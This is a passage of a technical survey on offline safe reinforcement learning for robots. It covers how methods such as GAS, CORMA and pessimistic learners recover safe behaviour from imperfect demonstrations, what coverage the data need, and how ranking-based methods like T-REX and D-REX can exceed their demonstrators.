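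This avoids wild estimates for untried actions, but it also removes the step that did the stitching. The label records what one operator went on to do, whereas Q describes the best that could follow. From the first junction, both recorded trips went on to incur a cost of 1. If a user asks for a total cost of 0 there, the model's output is a guess, because the training data contains no such example for that state.

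Memory can make it harder to combine the safe parts of different demonstrations. CDT predicts each action from several previous steps as well as the current state. In the recordings, a wait at the first junction is always followed by a rushed crossing at the second, so the model can learn to predict the rush from the wait.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GAS*, cut CDT's memory from ten steps to one on a task where a simulated car drives in circles, and its results were largely unchanged. They conclude that the memory was of little use. The result also suggests that the labels were the bigger obstacle to stitching on that task, since removing nearly all the memory didn't help.

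Goal-Assisted Stitching changes the labels by cutting each trajectory into segments of every length and recording the reward and cost of each one. A safe half-minute in an otherwise unsafe trip therefore gets its own cost of 0. Two additional networks then estimate the highest reward that the data show to be achievable for a given state and cost budget, and the cost that comes with it. The policy aims for these estimates instead of the user's request, which may be impossible.

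The highest recorded reward could be a fluke, so Liu and colleagues use an average that gives more weight to better outcomes, with the weighting set by α. At α = 0.5 it is the ordinary average, and at 0.9 outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much as outcomes below it. The method worked well with α from 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.5 it did about as badly as CDT, and at 0.99 it exceeded the cost limit on a drone task, apparently because it gave too much weight to lucky runs.

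Under tight cost limits, set at 10% to 30% of the highest cost for each task, GAS kept its average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, while CDT did so on 4. Over the eight tasks for which Liu and colleagues report averages, the two methods earned almost the same reward (0.66 and 0.67), but GAS incurred 67% of the permitted cost and CDT incurred 112%.

That is a real improvement in safety with no meaningful loss of reward. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly selects better stretches from safe data and doesn't build new safe trajectories by combining safe and unsafe data. This follows from the design, since each label still comes from one stretch of one trajectory. The method can identify A's clean half and B's clean half separately, but it never calculates their combined total, which is 0.

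### Generating the missing link

Sometimes the safe segments of different demonstrations don't connect. For example, operator A's safe segment might end on one side of a square and operator B's begin on the other, but no one has driven across it. A third family of methods generates the connecting segment and adds the joined trajectory to the training data.

Choosing which pieces to connect is hard because two points a metre apart may have a wall between them. *ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a network to place states on a map where distance represents the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. The method picks a target at a suitable distance and proposes actions for reaching it. It then uses a learned model of the robot's physics to predict where those actions would lead, and corrects them if they miss.

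This raised one learning method's average score on four simulated maze and football tasks from 18.6 to 36.8. When Yu and colleagues chose targets by straight-line distance instead, the score was 25.9, barely above the 24.6 from random targets. In one maze, the full method broke the simulated physics in 5.3% of cases, compared with 17.4% for an older way of filling the gap.

These scores all measure reward, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure safety. Generated links are more worrying for safety than for performance. If one link in twenty is physically impossible, the learner may waste some effort on it and still score well overall. But nobody has tried the link, so its safety is also a prediction, and that prediction is least reliable in places the demonstrators avoided, perhaps for a reason.

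### A test with no compliant trajectory

Most experiments leave some compliant trajectories in the data, so a good result might come from finding and copying those. Before training in *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) deleted every complete trajectory that satisfied all the cost limits, so every remaining demonstration broke at least one. Their simulated robots had to respect two or three of these limits at once, covering collisions or boundary crossings, driving too fast and, in the harder tasks, driving too slowly.

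The method is a sequence model with an additional stage. For each limit, a separate network trains on trajectories with a low cost on that limit and a fairly high reward, regardless of how they did on the other limits. An operator who speeds but never hits anything can still contribute training data to the collision network. Each network predicts how much reward is realistic within the remaining budget for its limit. A router network weights these predictions according to the robot's current state and budgets, and combines them into one target for the part of the system that chooses actions.

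In the results below, cost means the robot's cost divided by the limit on it, for whichever limit gives the highest ratio. A value above 1 is a violation.

| Method | Tasks within all limits | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, adapted to several limits | 1 of 12 | 1.52 | 80.2 |
| CORMA without the separate networks | 0 of 12 | 1.27 | 78.9 |
| CORMA built on a transformer | 5 of 12 | 1.11 | 80.4 |
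| CORMA | 12 of 12 | 0.97 | 80.2 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that a learner can keep to limits that every one of its demonstrations broke. Its average reward equalled that of the adapted CDT, so it didn't stay within the limits by standing still. The separate networks seem to matter a great deal, since the version without them failed on every task.

CORMA's perfect score in the stitching test should be read with caution. Its costs ranged from 0.93 to 0.98, so it passed each time by only a few per cent. Ni and colleagues compared it only with other sequence models in this test, although value-based methods should be good at this kind of problem. With ordinary data and a wider range of limits, CORMA complied in 26 of 30 cases. It complied in all 15 cases with two limits but only 11 of the 15 with three, so the perfect score may depend partly on which limits the stitching test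 used.

A test that averages each cost over trips before comparing it with its limit could also pass a learner that breaks a limit on every trip. Suppose half of the recorded trips use 50% of the collision budget and 140% of the speeding budget, and the other half do the reverse. A learner that copied each kind half the time would average 95% of each budget, so it would pass without stitching together parts of different trips. Reporting the share of trips that stay within all the limits would show whether this had happened.

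### How often methods still exceed the limit

The standard benchmark for offline safe learning, DSRL, has 38 simulated tasks, from rolling balls to cars in traffic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight methods on it with a cost limit of 10 for every task, stricter than usual. Their own method generates a stretch of trajectory at once, conditioned on the cost limit, and then adjusts it towards higher reward. Its average cost stayed within the limit on 36 tasks, compared with 27 for FISOR, the next best, 21 and 20 for two recent methods designed to adapt to changing limits, and 16 for CDT.

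Apart from the newest method, every method in this comparison exceeded the limit on more than a quarter of the tasks, often by a lot. One of the adaptable methods reached 35 times the limit on a task in which a car has to press buttons. The method of Chen and colleagues exceeded the limit on only two tasks, but it reached 2.7 and 4.6 times the limit on them. On two car tasks it stayed within the limit but accomplished little, earning a reward slightly below zero.

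A method can score well on this benchmark without stitching. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) succeeded on 35 of the 38 tasks, averaged over three more lenient limits, with a method that first deletes every trajectory over the limit. It then shifts the cost labels of the remaining trajectories so that all of them appear to start with the same budget, which lets the model learn from very cautious trajectories as well as borderline ones. This works only if some trajectories comply with the limit. In the two-junction example with a limit of 0, none do, so the method would have no data to train on.

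Whether compliant trajectories exist depends mostly on how strict the limit is. In the 100-step example, only 0.6% of trips have no unsafe action, but about 12% have at most two and 62% have at most five, so an experimenter who allows five has plenty of complete trips to copy. That may explain why cloning the compliant trajectories works fairly well in Su and colleagues' experiments, where it averaged 75% of the permitted cost on one large group of tasks. The same approach broke a limit on 9 of 10 tasks when Ni and colleagues imposed several limits at once. Fewer trips satisfy three limits at once than satisfy one, and a clone trained on a handful of trips has few examples to guide it when it drifts from them.

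### When the pieces don't join

The two-junction example works only if both operators use the same pavement. If operator A uses the north side of the street and operator B the south side, their recordings have no state in common, so the learner can't join the safe start of one to the safe finish of the other. Even on shared pavement, camera images hardly ever match exactly. In practice a network determines which states are similar enough to treat alike, and the quality of a stitched trip depends on how well it does this.

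The most dangerous errors involve states that look the same in the recordings but looked different to the operator. Suppose a car comes out of a blind driveway on 10% of visits. The operator can see a mirror opposite the driveway, but the recorded footage cuts it off. The operator crosses when the mirror is clear, waits when it isn't, and never has an accident. In 1,000 recorded visits, all 900 crossings and 100 waits have a cost of 0, and crossing is quicker. A learner that relies on the cost labels therefore crosses every time and drives in front of a car on 10% of visits. A clone crosses 90% of the time regardless of the mirror, so it drives in front of a car on 9% of visits. Both are far more dangerous than the operator, and the learner that uses the labels is slightly more dangerous than the clone.

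More recordings from the same camera wouldn't reveal the problem, because the operator's good judgement keeps the accidents out of the data. Wang and Zhang's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes an action in a given state always has the same outcome. That is false here if the state leaves out the mirror.

Hidden differences can also make it unsafe to join two accurately recorded trips. Suppose operator A's robot carries a heavy load and operator B's is empty, but the recordings don't include the weight, so the robots look identical on the pavement. If the loaded robot brakes as late as B's did at the second junction, it ends up in the road.

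One remedy is to include recent history in the state, since a few seconds of sluggish acceleration would reveal the load. But longer histories match less often. If the state includes the whole trip so far, A's pavement and B's pavement become different states, waiting at the first junction leads only to A's rushed crossing, and the Q for waiting goes back up to 1. Guarding against hidden information therefore removes some opportunities to stitch, and it is hard to know from the recordings alone how much history is enough.

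### Missing and mistaken cost labels

Stitching methods depend completely on the cost labels, whereas a clone doesn't. If the monitoring system doesn't record near misses at the second junction, crossing at once there has a recorded cost of 0 and saves 30 seconds. A stitching learner will then cross at once on every trip, while the clone will still do so half the time.

Occasional labelling errors can do similar damage, because a method that picks the lowest recorded cost will favour unsafe actions that are mislabelled as safe. Suppose that the recordings contain 20 unsafe crossings in much the same state and that each has a 5% chance of lacking its cost label. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them looks safe, and a learner that copies the crossing with the lowest recorded cost will then choose it. Averaging over all 20 would be much more robust, since the estimated cost would fall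 only from 1 to about 0.95. But averaging over every outcome that followed a state also stops a learner from stitching. Methods such as GAS therefore have to compromise between the average and the best case, and a setting too close to the best case can be unsafe, as with the drone that broke its limit at α = 0.99.

Predicting the missing labels with another network doesn't easily solve the problem. Chen and colleagues checked the cost predictors that some trajectory generators rely on and found that, across several tasks, their predictions had a low and unstable correlation with the true total cost.

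Unsafe steps are harder to spot in recordings that stop early. If a supervisor takes control one second before a collision would have happened and the log ends there, every step in the log has a cost of 0. Unless somebody labels the takeover itself as a cost, the steps that nearly caused the collision appear safe to reuse in a stitched trip.

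## What must the data cover for safe behaviour to be recoverable?

A learner can't reuse a safe action that nobody recorded, and one recording may not be enough to show that an action is safe. Its ability to recover safe behaviour therefore depends on how often each step of the safe course appears in the data. Theorists measure this with the concentrability coefficient, which can be close to its ideal value even when every demonstration includes an unsafe action.

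### Measuring coverage

For a policy π, let d(s, a) be its visit frequency: the share of its steps, over many trips, in which the robot is in state s and takes action a. Let μ(s, a) be the same share in the recordings. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the policy's concentrability coefficient as

C(π) = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a),

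where the maximum is over all states and actions. (Their version gives later steps less weight.) If the policy ever does something that the recordings don't contain, C(π) is infinite. C* is the coefficient of the best policy, which for now means the one with the lowest expected cost. It equals 1 if the data came entirely from that policy, and it can't be lower.

In the two-junction example, with equal numbers of recordings from operators A and B, the best policy waits at both junctions.

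| Step of the safe trip | Share of the safe policy's steps | Share of recorded steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the first junction | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 |
| Drive along the pavement | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Wait at the second junction | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 |

The largest ratio is 2, so C* = 2. If operator A supplied 90% of the recordings, only 10% of the recorded visits to the second junction would include a wait, and C* would rise to 10. If A and B used opposite pavements, nobody would have waited at the second junction after arriving from A's side, and C* would be infinite.

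Now suppose that a route has ten junctions and that ten operators supply equal numbers of recordings. Each operator rushes a different junction and waits at the other nine, so every recorded trip includes an unsafe crossing. At every junction, the safe policy always waits and the recordings show a wait 9 times in 10, so C* = 10/9, or about 1.11. In a second dataset, 1% of trips are safe at all ten junctions and the other 99% are unsafe at all ten, so C* = 100. By this measure, the first dataset is 90 times better, even though only the second contains any completely safe trips.

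The reason is that C* compares single steps, not whole trajectories. As Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, an older technique evaluates a new policy by reweighting complete trajectories, so the ratios for each step multiply. If operators act unsafely 60% of the time at each of 100 steps, the ratio for a policy that always acts safely is 2.5 per step but 2.5¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10³⁹, for the trajectory. Methods that work with states avoid this multiplication, as long as the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next.

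However, a low C* doesn't make copying safe. In the ten-junction example, a low-temperature copier would wait at every junction, because nine in ten operators do. But Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that for any C* between 1 and 2, there are problems in which choosing the most common action leaves a loss of at least C* − 1, however much data there is. With C* = 1.1, the most common action can be wrong in about 10% of situations.

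### Treating the unfamiliar as bad

A learner with cost labels can also fail despite good coverage if it trusts lucky results. Suppose operators have used a signalled crossing 1,000 times, with 10 near misses. They have also tried 20 shortcuts once each, and each shortcut has a 25% chance of a near miss. About 15 of the shortcuts will have no recorded near misses. A learner that picks the lowest average recorded cost will choose one of these, raising the risk of a near miss from 1% to 25%. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can persist however large the dataset is, even when more than 90% of the recordings show the best action.

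The remedy is pessimism: the learner assumes that an action is about as bad as the evidence allows. It adds a penalty b(a) to each action's average cost and picks the lowest total. One version of the penalty is

b(a) = √(log(2k/δ) / 2N(a)),

where k is the number of available actions, N(a) is the number of recordings of action a, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the penalties is too small. With 21 actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.06 for the signalled crossing and 1.83 for each shortcut. The totals are about 0.07 and at least 1.83, so the learner uses the signal. A shortcut would need about 730 recordings without a near miss to overtake it.

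On longer trips, the learner works backwards as before but includes the penalty at each step:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + b(s, a) + min Q(s′, a′).

A route through ten rarely recorded states therefore accumulates ten large penalties.

The resulting guarantee has a short proof. Let J(π) be the true expected cost of a policy and U(π) its pessimistic estimate, and suppose that U(π) is never below J(π). The learner chooses the policy π̂ with the lowest U. Then for any other policy π,

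J(π̂) ≤ U(π̂) ≤ U(π) = J(π) + [U(π) − J(π)].

So the learner's cost exceeds that of π by at most the amount by which it overestimated π's cost. Its errors on the other policies it rejected, however large, don't affect this bound.

That overestimate is small when the data cover π well. Jiang and Xie give a bound of the form

J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + K√(C(π)/n),

where n is the number of recorded steps and K depends on the length of the task, the largest possible cost, the size of the model class and the required confidence. Four times as much data halves the error, and a coefficient four times as large doubles it.

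### The best covered policy

This bound holds for every policy π at once, including those that resemble no demonstrator. The learner's cost therefore approaches that of the best covered policy, not that of the best demonstrator. In the ten-junction example, every operator has a cost of 1, while the policy that always waits has a cost of 0 and a coefficient of 1.11. Once there is enough data to bring the error term below 1, the learner is provably safer on average than every operator.

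With limited data, the most useful comparison may be with a less safe policy that the demonstrators showed more often. Suppose K = 10, one policy has a cost of 0 and a coefficient of 400, and another has a cost of 0.1 and a coefficient of 4. With 10,000 recorded steps, the bound is 2.0 from the first policy and 0.3 from the second. With 100 million, the bounds are 0.02 and 0.102. More data let the learner approach safer behaviour that the demonstrators seldom showed.

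A finite coefficient doesn't guarantee that the data contain the relevant action. Suppose a child runs out in front of the robot once in 10,000 steps and the operators brake half the time. The ratio there is only 2, but there is a 61% chance that 10,000 recorded steps include no example of braking for a child. Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound allows for such gaps because rare states contribute little to the average cost. That is reasonable for minor harms but less so for fatal ones. K grows with the largest possible cost, so if the worst accident becomes 100 times as costly, this bound requires 10,000 times as much data to keep the error the same. Because the worst accidents are rare, penalties that account for how much the costs vary can reduce the extra data needed.

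Longer tasks also require much more data. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' upper bound, doubling the effective length of the task multiplies the data needed for a given error by 32. Their lower bound, which applies to every possible method, implies a factor of at least 8 when the demonstrators depart noticeably from the best policy. The true factor is somewhere in between, and Rashidinejad and colleagues expect better penalties to bring it close to 8.

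### Covering one policy or covering all of them

Before pessimism became common, guarantees usually required the data to cover every policy the learner might consider. In the ten-junction data, a policy that rushes every junction has a coefficient of 10, because only one recorded crossing in ten is rushed. The coefficient for covering all policies is therefore 10, compared with 1.11 for covering the safe policy.

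Meeting this older requirement would mean recording plenty of dangerous behaviour, because the data become worse by its standard as the demonstrators become more careful. With 100 operators who each rush a different one of 100 junctions, the safe policy's coefficient improves to 1.01, but the coefficient of the policy that always rushes rises to 100. If nobody ever rushed, the always-rush policy's coefficient would be infinite.

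This requirement may also be impossible to meet. If every choice leads to a different place and the paths never rejoin, 20 choices between two actions produce 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. Jiang and Xie point out that the largest coefficient is then at least a million for any dataset. Pessimism needs coverage of only one good policy. If nobody has driven the robot into a canal, the learner doesn't need an accurate estimate of how bad that would be, because the penalty for unfamiliar actions keeps the robot away from the canal.

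### What changes with a cost limit

The guarantees above are for a learner that only minimises cost. They are weaker when the learner has to maximise reward under a cost limit.

One difficulty is correctly adjusting the multiplier λ, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. The learner needs an accurate estimate of its current policy's cost, not just a cautious one. But the policies it tries along the way may do things that rarely appear in the recordings. Many earlier analyses therefore needed the data to cover all these intermediate policies.

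*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) avoids this by reweighting the recorded steps. The weight for a state and action is the ratio d(s, a) / μ(s, a), so C* is the largest weight the best policy needs. In the two-junction data, the safe trip gives a weight of 2 to each wait, 1 to the pavement and 0 to each rushed crossing. The weighted average of the recorded costs then equals the cost of the safe trip. The weights must also be consistent, since a robot can't leave the second junction more often than it arrives there.

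Their guarantee rests on four main assumptions:

- The data cover an optimal policy, meaning one that earns the most reward within the limits, and the learner knows an upper bound C* on its coefficient.
- Some policy satisfies every limit with a margin φ to spare.
- The learner's model class can represent the value of every policy under consideration, for reward and for certain combinations of reward and cost.
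- The set of weights that the learner considers includes the correct ones for the optimal policy.

With high probability, the learner then comes within ε of the optimal reward and may exceed each limit by up to ε. Here ε is of order C*√(log(M)/n), and M grows with the size of the model classes, the number of limits and the required confidence. The error shrinks at the same rate as before when data are added, but it grows with C* rather than its square root. If C* doubles, keeping the error the same therefore takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

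An engineer could compensate by training with a stricter limit, at least ε below the real one. That works only if some covered policy can meet the stricter limit with a margin. Also, the constants in such bounds are seldom known well enough to calculate ε.

When the limit is 0, no policy can satisfy it with room to spare, because costs can't be negative. The second assumption therefore fails even for the perfect two-junction trip. Ko and colleagues suggest relaxing the limit slightly to create a margin. If the relaxed limit and the error together allow an average cost of 0.05 per trip, and each unsafe event has a cost of at least 1, then at most 5% of trips can include an unsafe event. But this doesn't limit how bad the worst trip can be.

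Wang and Zhang set a stricter goal, an expected cost of exactly 0, which rules out all violations because costs can't cancel each other out. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) likewise distinguishes limiting expected cost from requiring every state to be safe. A stricter goal doesn't remove statistical error, though, and a finite set of recordings can't rule out a danger too rare to appear in it.

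The constrained guarantee is also weaker because it requires the data to cover the optimal policy. Without cost limits, Ko and colleagues prove that their learner can compete with any policy the data cover. Suppose that the best permitted route uses a path that nobody recorded, but the data cover a safe route that is slightly slower. The proof then doesn't rule out that the learner exceeds the cost limit and earns more reward than the slower route would.

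Their method was the only one of eight tested to keep its average cost within the limit on all eight simulated tasks. It used 30% of the permitted cost on average. But its average reward was also low, at 0.30 compared with 0.52 for copying only the compliant trajectories, and it earned almost no reward on two tasks with a four-legged robot. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that two earlier methods with a strong theoretical basis performed poorly on the standard benchmarks.

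### Two worlds with the same data

When C* is infinite, no learning method can reliably find the safe behaviour from the data alone. Suppose every operator crosses a road at a cost of 1. There is also an underpass, which nobody has used. In World 1, the underpass is safe and costs 0. In World 2, it floods without warning and costs M > 1. The worlds are otherwise identical.

1. No recording includes the underpass, so both worlds produce the same data.
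2. The learner's behaviour depends only on the data and perhaps some random numbers. It therefore takes the underpass with the same probability, p, in both worlds.
3. In World 1, the best possible cost is 0 and the learner's expected cost is 1 − p. Its shortfall is 1 − p.
4. In World 2, the best possible cost is 1 and the learner's expected cost is 1 + p(M − 1). Its shortfall is p(M − 1).
5. A higher p reduces the first shortfall and increases the second. The larger of the two is smallest when p = 1/M, where both equal 1 − 1/M.

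Every method has a shortfall of at least 1 − 1/M in at least one of the worlds. This bound is 0.5 if M = 2 and 0.99 if M = 100, and a shortfall of 0.99 is almost as bad as never considering the underpass. A bigger network or a million more recordings of people crossing the road would not lower the bound.

Pessimism sets p to 0, which is right in World 2 but leaves the learner just as unsafe as its demonstrators in World 1. This is usually sensible, because M might be very large. But when the demonstrators' behaviour is extremely dangerous, staying close to it is not cautious in the ordinary sense.

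The argument also shows that nobody can work out C* from the recordings alone. C* is infinite in World 1, where the best policy uses the underpass, and 1 in World 2, where the best policy is what the operators already do. One can still check whether the data support a particular candidate policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) recommends estimating coverage before using a learned policy, and waiting for more data if coverage is poor.

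The learner needs something other than the recordings to tell the two worlds apart, such as a flood map, a supervised test drive or experience of similar underpasses. Assumptions about similarity can also separate them. If how dangerous an underpass is depends only on its slope and drainage, and the data include enough variation in both, the learner can estimate the danger of one it has never seen. Jiang and Xie describe measures of coverage that remain finite in such cases. But the assumption now rules out World 2, so if it is false, the learner may drive confidently into the water.

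A similar argument applies to actions that demonstrators took only rarely. If the underpass appears in one of every C recordings, then n recordings provide n/C results from it. Distinguishing two levels of risk that differ by ε takes roughly 1/ε² results, so n has to be about C/ε². With C = 10, it takes about 1,000 recordings to detect a difference of 0.1 and about 100,000 to detect a difference of 0.01, though distinguishing two very small risks takes fewer. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a matching limit for single decisions. When C* is at least 2, no method can guarantee an error much below √(C*/n), so any method needs more recordings to guarantee the same error when coverage is worse. Pessimism achieves this limit apart from a logarithmic factor.

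### When labels are worth more than good demonstrations

Copying is simpler than these methods and sometimes just as good. Kumar and colleagues compared copying with offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards. They found that when the data come exactly from the best policy (C* = 1), no method can improve on copying without further assumptions. All the remaining error comes from states missing from the recordings, where the rewards don't help.

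Rewards can help when the demonstrators are noisy, when the learner starts from different places, or when few states are critical. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if a large set of actions is nearly as good as the best one and the remaining actions are clearly worse. A wide, empty pavement is non-critical because many directions work, while a narrow gap between a wall and the road is critical.

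At a non-critical state, many actions are good, and a learner with rewards needs to find only one of them, whereas a copier reproduces the demonstrators' mixture of good and bad actions. A low-temperature copier, which favours the most common action, can also do badly there, because the good choices are spread over many actions and a bad action can be the most common. At a critical state, neither method has an advantage. In a simplified setting with good coverage of every state, Kumar and colleagues proved that offline reinforcement learning does at least as well as copying, up to constant factors, if a trajectory includes about one critical state on average.

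They also found that flawed data can be more useful than expert data. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, copying expert demonstrations succeeded 15–33% of the time. A pessimistic learner succeeded 24–52% of the time with the same expert data and 86–92% of the time with an equal amount of noisy data, which included failed attempts. The noisy data presumably helped because it covered states away from the expert's usual path, so the learner could find out how to return.

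These results concern success at the task, not safety. A state can be critical for one but not the other. On a towpath, for example, many speeds and directions will get a robot to its destination, but some of the directions lead into the canal. Failed attempts that are harmless in a simulator may be near misses with people on a real street. When every state was critical, as in a simulated walk along a cliff, copying did best if the demonstrations were perfect and began where the learner did.

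Later results from safety benchmarks further limit the case for offline reinforcement learning. In Ko and colleagues' comparison, copying all the data averaged 336% of the permitted cost. Three reinforcement learning methods that estimate values averaged 112%, 311% and 380%, so two of them were about as unsafe as copying everything. Copying only the compliant trajectories averaged 82%, but that method can't be used on the ten-junction data because they contain no compliant trajectories.

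Another limitation is the need for tuning. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the pessimistic learner trained on expert data generally did no better than copying until they adjusted its settings. Its untuned success rates on the robot-arm tasks were 12–23%. They tuned it using only the recorded data, which matters for safety because testing settings on the street would put people at risk.

### When good coverage is not enough

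Even with excellent coverage, a learner can fail because its model class is unsuitable. When it works backwards, it fits each round of estimates to the results of the previous round. Jiang and Xie describe a classic case in which these estimates grow without limit, even though the learner has infinite data and its model class contains the correct answer. The class must also contain the intermediate targets. A larger network won't necessarily fix this, because it can produce new intermediate targets that it can't fit.

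*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows how a large number of states can hinder stitching. In its example, some recordings show which intermediate states an action leads to, and others show what follows from those states. If no intermediate state appears twice, the learner can't connect the action with its consequences. With m intermediate states, the data needed can grow in proportion to √m, up to a ceiling set by the other parameters. A million slightly different camera images of the same pavement could cause this problem unless the learner recognises that they show the same place.

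*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, gives a more extreme result. Even if the correct values are a weighted sum of d known features and the data cover those features well, the learner may need on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples for a task of H steps, which is about 95 trillion for 10 features and 20 steps. Covering the states and actions themselves is not always enough either, without stronger assumptions about the model class. So assuming that similar underpasses have similar costs helps only if the similarity also holds through the whole backwards calculation.

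Finally, the learner needs information about what counts as harm. Most of these theorems take the costs as given. If the recordings contain no unsafe events, they can't show whether operators avoided a courtyard because it was dangerous or because they had no deliveries there. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) handles such data by giving the learner a description of the constraint along with the safe recordings. A learner can also infer the costs from the demonstrators' choices, but this requires assumptions about why the demonstrators made them.

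A learner needs all of the following, and more of one doesn't make up for the lack of another.

| Requirement | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Somebody took a safe action in each situation that matters | The data can't distinguish a safe alternative from a disastrous one |
| The safe actions connect through shared states | The safe pieces exist, but the learner can't join them into a trip |
| Each safe step appears often enough | Lucky results mislead the learner, or pessimism rejects a safe action for lack of evidence |
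| The recorded costs reflect the real harms | The learner minimises the wrong quantity, however much data it has |
| The model class suits the whole calculation | The estimates can be wrong or grow without limit, even with unlimited data |

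## Can comparing imperfect demonstrations reveal safer behaviour than any of them?

Stitching requires that a demonstrator took the safe action and that someone assigned a penalty to each harm. Learning from comparisons sometimes requires neither. Suppose that passing a pedestrian with a gap of less than a metre is unsafe, and that three operators leave gaps of 20, 40 and 60 centimetres. A learner that copies them can leave at most 60 centimetres, and stitching doesn't help because nobody left a metre. But if someone ranks the three trips by safety, a learner can infer that wider gaps are safer and leave a metre and a half.

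This only works if the pattern continues beyond the recordings. On a narrow pavement, a metre and a half puts the robot in the road, and the ranking doesn't show that this is worse.

### Judging is often easier than doing

A passenger who can't drive can still tell which of two taxi rides was more dangerous. The driver has to choose an action several times a second without knowing what comes next, while the passenger only has to notice how the ride turned out. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, point out that some people do a task well but struggle to do it by remote control, and that others lack the precision, timing or physical ability. These people can judge a demonstration better than they can give one, so a learner can gain from having their judgements as well as their demonstrations.

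People can also compare demonstrations without inventing a numerical scale. Most would agree that a near miss is worse than letting a wheel run onto the grass, though few could say whether the near miss deserves a penalty of 3 or 30.

Rankings can also contain information that good demonstrations leave out. Suppose operators always cross a canal by the bridge, and the alternatives are a muddy detour and going through the water. A reward of 1 for the bridge and 0 for everything else explains their behaviour. But if the bridge closes, a learner with that reward has no reason to choose the detour over the water. A ranking of all three routes, with the detour above the water, would give it a reason. Brown and colleagues prove that such cases exist, using a small example with three actions.

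### T-REX: from a ranking to a policy

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that works in four steps.

1. Someone ranks the recorded trajectories from worst to best. The method uses only the states in them, so it can learn from video without knowing which actions the demonstrator took.
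2. The method cuts short clips from pairs of trajectories and labels the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one. A dozen recordings yield thousands of labelled pairs.
3. A neural network learns to assign a reward to each state, so that the better clip in each pair has the higher total.
4. A policy practises by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect as much of this learned reward as it can.

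The third step uses a pairwise loss. If R is the total learned reward of a clip, the loss for one pair is

−log [ exp(R(better)) / (exp(R(better)) + exp(R(worse))) ].

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct ranking. If the better clip has a total of 2 and the worse one has 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore raises the reward of states common in better clips and lowers the reward of states common in worse ones. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, and developers also use it to train language models.

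Older methods looked for a reward under which the demonstrations were nearly optimal, so the learner could do little better than the demonstrator. T-REX looks for a reward that scores better demonstrations above worse ones, and such a reward can give still higher scores to behaviour that improves on the best demonstration.

Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari video games. For each game they recorded 12 runs by partly trained agents, ranked them by true score and hid the scores from the reward network. The learner beat the best recorded run in seven games and more than doubled that run's score in four. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. When the demonstrators were human novices, the learner beat the best recording in three of five games.

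### D-REX: rankings without a judge

D-REX, which Brown and colleagues published later the same year, doesn't need anyone to rank the recordings. It clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone while replacing a share of its actions with random ones. It assumes that more noise means worse behaviour, so it ranks noisier runs lower and passes the ranked runs to T-REX. For the Atari games, it made 20 runs at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%.

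If the clone takes the right action with probability β and there are many actions to choose from, the share of wrong actions at noise level ε is about 1 − β(1 − ε). With β = 0.8, this share rises from 20% without noise to 60% at ε = 0.5 and nearly 100% at ε = 1. The demonstrator only has to be clearly better than random.

The two experiments used different demonstrations, so the scores below can be used to compare each learner with its own demonstrators, but not the two methods with each other. Each learner's score is from the best of three training runs.

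| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

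D-REX also beat the best demonstration on two simulated robots that had to run forwards. Its worst run beat the demonstrator's worst run in six of the seven games, which Brown and colleagues describe as learning safer policies. But a low score isn't the same as harm. The closest thing to a safety result is in Seaquest, a submarine game, where the learned reward heavily penalised being about to hit an enemy. The network learned this penalty because random steering made collisions common in the noisy runs.

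But the same reasoning can make an unsafe habit look good. Suppose an operator always cuts across a driveway without looking. The clone does the same, while a clone with a lot of noise wanders about and seldom reaches the driveway. Cutting across is more common in the higher-ranked runs, so the network is likely to reward it. Noise can therefore reveal dangers that the demonstrator avoids with some skill, but not those it runs into on purpose.

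Two details of this method hardly matter in a video game but would matter on a street. First, making the noisy runs means letting a robot drive badly. Second, because their learner sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards, Brown and colleagues added a few runs in which the player did nothing and ranked them below all the others. They acknowledge that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky settings. A delivery robot trained this way could learn that stopping is worse than driving at random.

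### When the learner is guaranteed to do better

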